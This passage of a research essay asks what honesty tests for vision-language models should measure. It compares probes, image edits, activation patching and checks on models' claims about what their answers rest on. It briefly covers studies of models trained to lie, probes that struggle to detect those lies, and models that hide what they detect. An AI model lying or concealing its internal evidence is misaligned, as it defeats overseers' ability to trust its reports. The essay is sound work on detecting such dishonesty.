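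The proposal is therefore a hypothesis, as Ben-Levi and colleagues say, and they ran no causal tests of it. One test would be to train a probe to predict nodule size from the model's activations on real scans, then apply it when the model describes an 8 mm nodule in a missing scan. If the probe outputs 8 mm before the model produces the number, and patching in the activations for a 15 mm nodule changes the description to match, the model would have an internal state that functions as an image. On function-based theories of content, that state could misrepresent a scan in the same way as a state produced by a real scan.

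### Can a probe show what a model believes?

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* says that a model "knows" the answer when its activations contain the right number early on, even if it then gives a wrong one. If the model did know, its wrong answer would look like a lie. But we can read a great deal from activations that we wouldn't call knowledge. A thermometer outside a house contains information about the temperature, but someone inside who hasn't looked at it doesn't know how cold it is.

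The case that a model knows something is in one respect stronger when the information reaches the model's final step. *RepProbe* (2026) tested whether models could count repeated actions in videos. A linear probe gave the count more accurately than the model did, although it read the same activations from which the model produces its answer. The model's last step is also linear, so in principle it could have picked out the count too. But it had not learned to do so, and the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model used the information.

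Function-based theories suggest a stricter test. Training changes a model according to its outputs, so training can't have preserved an internal state for the information it carries if that information never affected any output. Such a state wouldn't have the function of representing the banana's colour, even if a probe could read the colour from it. But a colour state that doesn't affect the answer to one question may affect the answers to many others. If a model calls the banana yellow, but says that it isn't ripe yet and picks it out when asked for the green fruit, then the colour does guide some of the model's answers, and there would be some reason to speak of a belief that its first answer contradicted.

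Research on text-only models shows that such beliefs are hard to find with a probe. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reviews the objection that a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones may instead pick up what people commonly believe, or what is true from someone else's point of view. Such a probe might respond to "bananas are yellow" as a common belief and indicate that the model believes the green banana is yellow.

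Another approach is to establish the model's belief first and test the probe against it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what it says consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and checks for consistency across five responses to each question. It then tests whether probes can recover that belief while the model plays a character who denies it. For *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers trained 13 models to lie and used the models' written reasoning to verify what they believed. Two kinds of probe and other detection methods did poorly on these models, although they detected lies fairly well when a prompt told a model to lie.

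For images, researchers could add probes to a pressure test like the one suggested earlier for X-rays. If a model names a colour correctly until someone pressures it, they could check whether a probe still finds that colour in the activations, and whether patching that representation changes the model's answers elsewhere. This would not help with the green banana that a model calls yellow however we ask, because we have no honest answer to compare with the activations. Finding "green" with a probe would not show whether the model believes the banana is green.

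## Which notion should tests of honesty target, and do current tests tell them apart?

A test of honesty should give different results for honest and dishonest answers. To see which tests could do this, suppose a user asks a model what colour the banana in a photograph is. In the first five cases below, the model answers, "The photograph shows a yellow banana."

- Lucky guess: the banana is yellow, but the model recognises it by its shape and reports the usual colour of bananas.
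- Double support: the banana is yellow and the model reads its colour, but its prior is so strong that it would have called a green banana yellow too.
- Wrong feature: the banana is yellow, but the model has taken the colour from a yellow lemon beside it.
- Override: the banana is green and an internal state registers green, but the prior outweighs it.
- Misreading: the banana is green, but the encoder registers it as yellow.
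- Disclosed guess: the photograph is black and white, and the model says, "I can't see the colour, but the banana is probably yellow." In fact it was yellow.

| Case | Causal grounding | Informational grounding | Representational grounding | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | No | No | No | No, it presents a guess as a reading |
| Double support | Yes, on Le Catt's view; no, on Lewis's | No | Yes | Yes |
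| Wrong feature | No, the lemon is the cause | Only if the two fruits' colours tend to match | Yes, if the state's function is to give the banana's colour | Yes, but mistaken about the source |
| Override | No | No | No, the answer does not come from the state for green | No; a lie only if that state is a belief |
| Misreading | Yes | Yes, on accounts that allow for errors | Yes, but mistaken | Yes |
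| Disclosed guess | No | No | No | Yes |

The informational column assumes that the model treats other bananas as it treats this one, except that in the misreading case it usually gets colours right.

None of the three notions fully matches the last column. Representational grounding comes closest, differing only for the disclosed guess. But if a model read every colour correctly and deliberately named a different one, its statements would come from the right internal state and still be dishonest.

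The lucky guess is the hardest case to judge. A model that can't tell its guesses from what it reads from the image might be sincere when it says "the photograph shows", like a person with a false memory. The table lists the answer as dishonest because it gives the user an assurance that nothing in the model supports. Someone who thinks dishonesty requires contradicting one's own belief would call it an error instead.

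### What each test would return

For the next table, we assume that testers in the missing-image test remove the photograph without telling the model, and that the model then answers from its prior. The altered-image test changes only the banana's colour and records only the colour word in the model's answer. The probe tests for the banana's colour.

| Case | Accuracy score | Missing-image test | Altered-image test | Probe |
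|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | Right | Still "yellow" | Still "yellow" | Probably yellow |
| Double support | Right | Still "yellow" | Still "yellow" | Yellow |
| Wrong feature | Right | Still "yellow" | Still "yellow" | Probably yellow |
| Override | Wrong | Still "yellow" | Still "yellow" | Green |
| Misreading | Wrong | Still "yellow" | Follows large changes | Yellow |
| Disclosed guess | Right | Still "yellow" | Still "yellow" | Nothing, or yellow inferred from the shape |
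| Cases the test can't separate | The four right answers from each other; override from misreading | All six | All except misreading | All except override, and perhaps the disclosed guess |

The probe may return "yellow" for a lucky guess because the colour can be present in the activations without affecting the answer. Only a grader who reads the whole sentence can identify the disclosed guess. Many automatic graders look for the colour word and would score the disclosed guess the same as the lucky one.

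The lucky-guess, double-support and wrong-feature cases give the same result on all four tests, although the model reads the banana's colour only in the double-support case. Two small changes to the altered-image test would help separate them. Recording probabilities would show some effect of the banana's colour in the double-support case, and recolouring the lemon would reveal the wrong-feature case.

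Real models can also have similar accuracy but base their answers on different things. In Hong and Quan's study, Molmo2-4B answered 71.3% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 72.1%, but Molmo answered nearly every question about a black picture and Qwen fewer than half. The study's scores for registering the blank and depending on the image were little better than chance at predicting whether a particular answer was right. Errors can also be ambiguous. Meivar and colleagues point out that a wrong estimate of size doesn't show whether the model failed to recognise the object or misjudged how large it appeared.

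### Dependence on the relevant evidence

Tests of honesty could target whether a statement depends on the part of the image that makes it true or false. This has the advantage of being testable. A researcher can recolour a banana in the image and check whether the model's answer changes to match, without having to decide whether the model has beliefs or what its internal states are for. *Evidence-RL* argues that a reward based only on a model's text can't distinguish between an answer based on the evidence and the same answer reached by a shortcut. If so, any test of grounding has to intervene on the image or the model.

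More data of the ordinary kind won't help. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) considers the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. It calls a model $\theta$ a "mirage solution" if the model ignores the image and still satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \le \min_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}(\theta') + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small margin. Suppose 99% of the bananas in the training photographs are yellow. A model that always gives "yellow" a probability of 0.99 has a loss of only about 0.08 bits per banana more than one that reads every colour perfectly. In a caption of 20 words, that is 0.004 bits per word. Collecting more photographs in the same proportions leaves the difference unchanged, whereas photographs of green bananas would increase it.

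OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on requests with missing images, so the paper's claim that training data never contain absent or mismatched images is too strong as a general one. But the argument still explains why developers have to add such examples deliberately.

The main objection is that dependence doesn't show whether the model is sincere. The model from the earlier example that reverses every fracture report would pass a test of dependence. The disclosed guess would fail it despite being honest, because the guess doesn't depend on the banana's colour. If a company rewarded dependence alone, a model would get no reward for admitting that the photograph was black and white.

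### Information

A user may not care how a model reached its answer, as long as the answer reduces their uncertainty about the truth. Information measures that reduction directly. We can estimate it using only the model's answers and the correct ones for a representative set of images, so this also works for models whose internals are not public.

Hong and Quan give an example of a measure that is useful across a whole collection of answers. They used their scores to choose which half of each model's answers to keep, and accuracy on that half was on average 4.7 percentage points higher than on the full set. Keeping a random half made almost no difference. The method did not help Pixtral-12B, the model that had most often answered questions about a black picture despite registering that it was black.

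But honesty is a property of particular statements, while information can only be measured over a population of images. If a shop stops selling green bananas, a model's statements about the colour of its bananas no longer carry information, but they don't become less honest. A model that copies reliable captions can also score as well on information as one that reads the photographs, though only the second is reporting what it sees when it says "the photograph shows". Information is still a good measure of whether answers are worth having, and we should report it for the images that users will send.

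### Representation

The best argument for making representation the target of honesty tests is that it separates a misreading from an override, a difference much like that between an honest error and a lie.

It is hard to establish what the model represents. A probe can find "green" in activations that have no effect on the answer, as the disagreement over Zhang's patching results shows. Even if the activations do affect the answer, what they represent may depend on how training shaped them. And outsiders can't examine the activations of most commercial models.

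Better statistics solve only part of this problem. Veikherman and colleagues calculate an upper bound as well as a lower one for the share $\mu$ of errors in which the model had encoded the evidence. They highlight the object, for example by drawing a box around it, and use

$$\mu \le \frac{P(\text{evidence found})}{P(\text{evidence found after highlighting})}.$$

If the probe found evidence in 80% of errors, and in 90% after highlighting, the true share would be at most 89%. But this again describes only how common unused evidence is across a population, so we can't use it to determine whether this answer about this banana was a misreading or an override.

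### The accuracy of the claim of basis

The fourth candidate is to compare what a statement conveys about its source with its actual source. This gives a plausible result in all six cases, and nobody has to decide what the model believes. "The photograph shows" is false of the lucky guess and the override, and true of double support and the misreading. It is half true of the wrong feature, because the colour came from the photograph but not from the banana. The disclosed guess gets full credit because it is presented as a guess.

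Accurate claims about the basis for an answer also help people who have to rely on it. Suppose 90% of bananas are yellow and 10% are green. A model reads the colour perfectly in half of its photographs and guesses "yellow" for the other half, which are black and white. If it says "the photograph shows" every time, its reports of yellow are right 94.7% of the time, and its answers carry 0.19 bits of information about the colour on average. If it labels its guesses, yellow is always right when the model says it read the colour, and right 90% of the time when it says it guessed. The answers then carry 0.23 bits, about a quarter more, even though the colour named for each photograph is the same as before.

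The main objection is that we need a measure of a statement's basis that doesn't come from the model's own account. The closest existing test is in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026). The researchers gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, two inputs at a time, such as a film's plot summary and its poster. Each model named the film's genres and the genres it would have named from each input alone. The researchers then supplied each input alone and compared the model's actual answers with its predictions.

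The models' accounts were often wrong. On the films, the accounts implied that only the summary was enough by itself in 48.8% of cases, but this was true in 25.5%. They implied that neither input was enough by itself in 14.3% of cases, but this was true in 38.0%.

The researchers also gave the models one input and asked what they would answer if they had both. In the median setting, the models predicted that the missing input would change the genres they chose for 9.6% of films, but it changed them for 70.1%. Some of this gap comes from the prompt, which mentioned that repeating the current answer was normal. Without that hint, the median predicted rate for two of the models rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. When models said that one input was not enough, they were usually right, but they said so in only 13.9% of the cases where the answer changed.

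These comparisons show which inputs would have been enough, which aren't always the inputs the answer was based on. In cases of double support, where either input alone gives the same answer, the test can't show which one the model used. For a smaller set of 55 driving questions, Javadov and colleagues knew which cameras showed the evidence. When the models' accounts singled out one set of cameras, it was the right set 97.3% of the time, compared with 86.9% when the behavioural measure singled one out. On these questions the self-reports were a better guide to where the evidence was than the measure meant to check them, although a model could name the right cameras without having used them.

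Researchers can also get an independent measure by creating the basis for a model's statement themselves, so that they know its source. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added a pattern for a concept, such as "airplane", to a model's activations, then asked the model what it saw, whether anyone had injected a thought, and what the thought was.

With a plain grey image, Gemma-3-27B correctly reported the concept as an injected thought rather than something it saw in about 35% of trials, and it almost never reported an injection when there was none. When the image showed an unrelated object, the rate fell to 3%. When the pattern was injected at the image tokens instead, the model reported seeing the object in nearly half of the trials and almost never reported an injection. The same kind of change put an absent object into 87% of its captions for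 real photographs. None of the other five models reliably identified injected thoughts.

A model that says it sees a pizza after such an injection resembles Grice's patient, who seems to see a clock because an expert is stimulating the patient's brain. The model's report is wrong about its source but may still be sincere. This fits Hua and colleagues' results. When they swapped the labels that marked the image and the caption, three of the best models still identified the image mostly by the kind of content it contained. A concept that arrives in the form of image content may therefore count as "seen" for the model. An inaccurate claim about what a statement is based on is a failure of honesty in the sense that matters to a user, but it doesn't prove an intention to deceive.

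A third measure uses conflicts between sources. *VTK-Bench* (2026) gives a model several answer options, each matching the image, an accompanying text or the prior, then repeats the question with the sources assigned to different options. In one question about counting objects, gemma-4-31B-it chose option C the first time and option B the second, matching the image both times. This method identifies the basis of an answer well when the sources disagree, but not when they all support the same answer, as they usually do for the color of a banana.

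### Different targets for different uses

One response is that tests of honesty need more than one target. After reviewing 116 works in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang (2026) concludes that faithfulness to a source, factual correctness, informativeness and the share of questions answered need separate measures. Huang gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. If someone asks who holds the office today, copying that name is faithful to the passage but wrong, while giving the current holder's name is correct but unsupported by the passage. If the question is who held the office according to the passage, the previous holder's name is the right answer.

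The same seems true of images. A hospital that uses a model to read X-rays needs the model's reports to depend on the signs of disease and to carry information about the patients it treats. Misreadings should worry the hospital as much as lies, since either could lead to the wrong treatment. An investigator who suspects that a model is hiding what it detects needs to know what the model represents. An override is important evidence of such hiding, but a test that also flags honest misreadings would give the investigator false alarms.

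But people differ mostly in what they want besides honesty. The hospital and the investigator both need to know whether "the scan shows" is true. If the model's answer came from the patient's history instead, the doctor may count that history twice. The investigator needs a specific claim to compare with the model's internal states. How precise the claim must be depends on the use. "From the photograph" is enough for a child's picture book, but a doctor may need to know whether a diagnosis came from air in the chest or a tube.

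Tests of honesty should therefore check whether a model's claims about the basis for its answers are accurate. Dependence on the relevant evidence is the best available measure of the actual basis, and information shows how far users can rely on the answers. Representation matters for judging whether a false claim was a lie or a mistake. If developers could choose the target freely, they might report the measure on which their model did best, and a model with high accuracy could pass as honest without anyone examining its claims about images.

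### A combined test

A test that separated the six cases would have to combine several existing methods. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) shows how to do this in stages for questions about things in pictures. It first tests whether the model recognises the thing, then whether it still does when the picture is degraded. If the model answers the original question wrongly, the procedure repeats the question with the thing's name in it. A correct answer now means the model had the knowledge but could not recall it from the picture.

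This procedure sorts errors, however. A model that recognises the banana and gives the right colour counts as a success, whether it read the colour or guessed it. Four of the six cases involve a correct colour, so a test of honesty has to continue after a right answer. For the banana, it could have six steps:

1. Ask about the colour, and record the answer, the probability of each colour word and anything the model says about its source. Request a fuller account of the source in a separate run, because Javadov and colleagues found that asking for one can itself change the answer. This step identifies the disclosed guess. Researchers can do all of it today, except that some commercial models don't provide the probabilities.

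2. Remove the photograph without mentioning it, and record the prior. If the colour word changes, the photograph made a difference. If it stays the same, the test has to continue. This step exists, and studies such as Asadi and colleagues' have used it widely.

3. Restore the photograph and recolour the banana, then recolour other objects instead. As a control, pass the photograph through the editing software without changing its content. In a lucky guess, neither the banana's colour nor the lemon's has much effect. With double support, the banana's colour changes the probabilities but not the answer. In the wrong-feature case, the lemon's colour matters and the banana's does not. In a misreading, a large enough change to the banana changes the answer. Studies such as *Believing Is Seeing* compare edits to an object with edits elsewhere, but researchers have to choose the edits. They will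 find the lemon's influence only if they think of testing it, and no general method yet finds every such feature.

4. Train a probe on fruit of every shape in every colour, so that it can't infer the colour from the shape, and apply it to the green bananas that the model called yellow. "Green" suggests an override and "yellow" a misreading. Such probes exist for open models, but their results are reliable only for groups of errors.

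5. For a suspected override, replace the activations that carry green with those from a yellow banana. In the earlier example the probability of "yellow" would rise from 0.73 to 0.99, which would show that green had been pulling against the answer. Then ask whether the banana is ripe and which fruit in the picture is green, with and without the replacement. If those answers also change, there is some reason to call the state a belief. Patching itself exists. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used it on answers that had followed the image, but a test that combines overridden answers with related questions does not yet exist.

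6. Compare the source the model claimed in step 1 with the basis found in steps 2 to 5, and score the claim separately from the colour. Javadov and colleagues do this for whole inputs, such as a summary or a poster. No established test does it for a single feature, so none can yet check whether "the photograph shows a yellow banana" rests on the colour of the banana.
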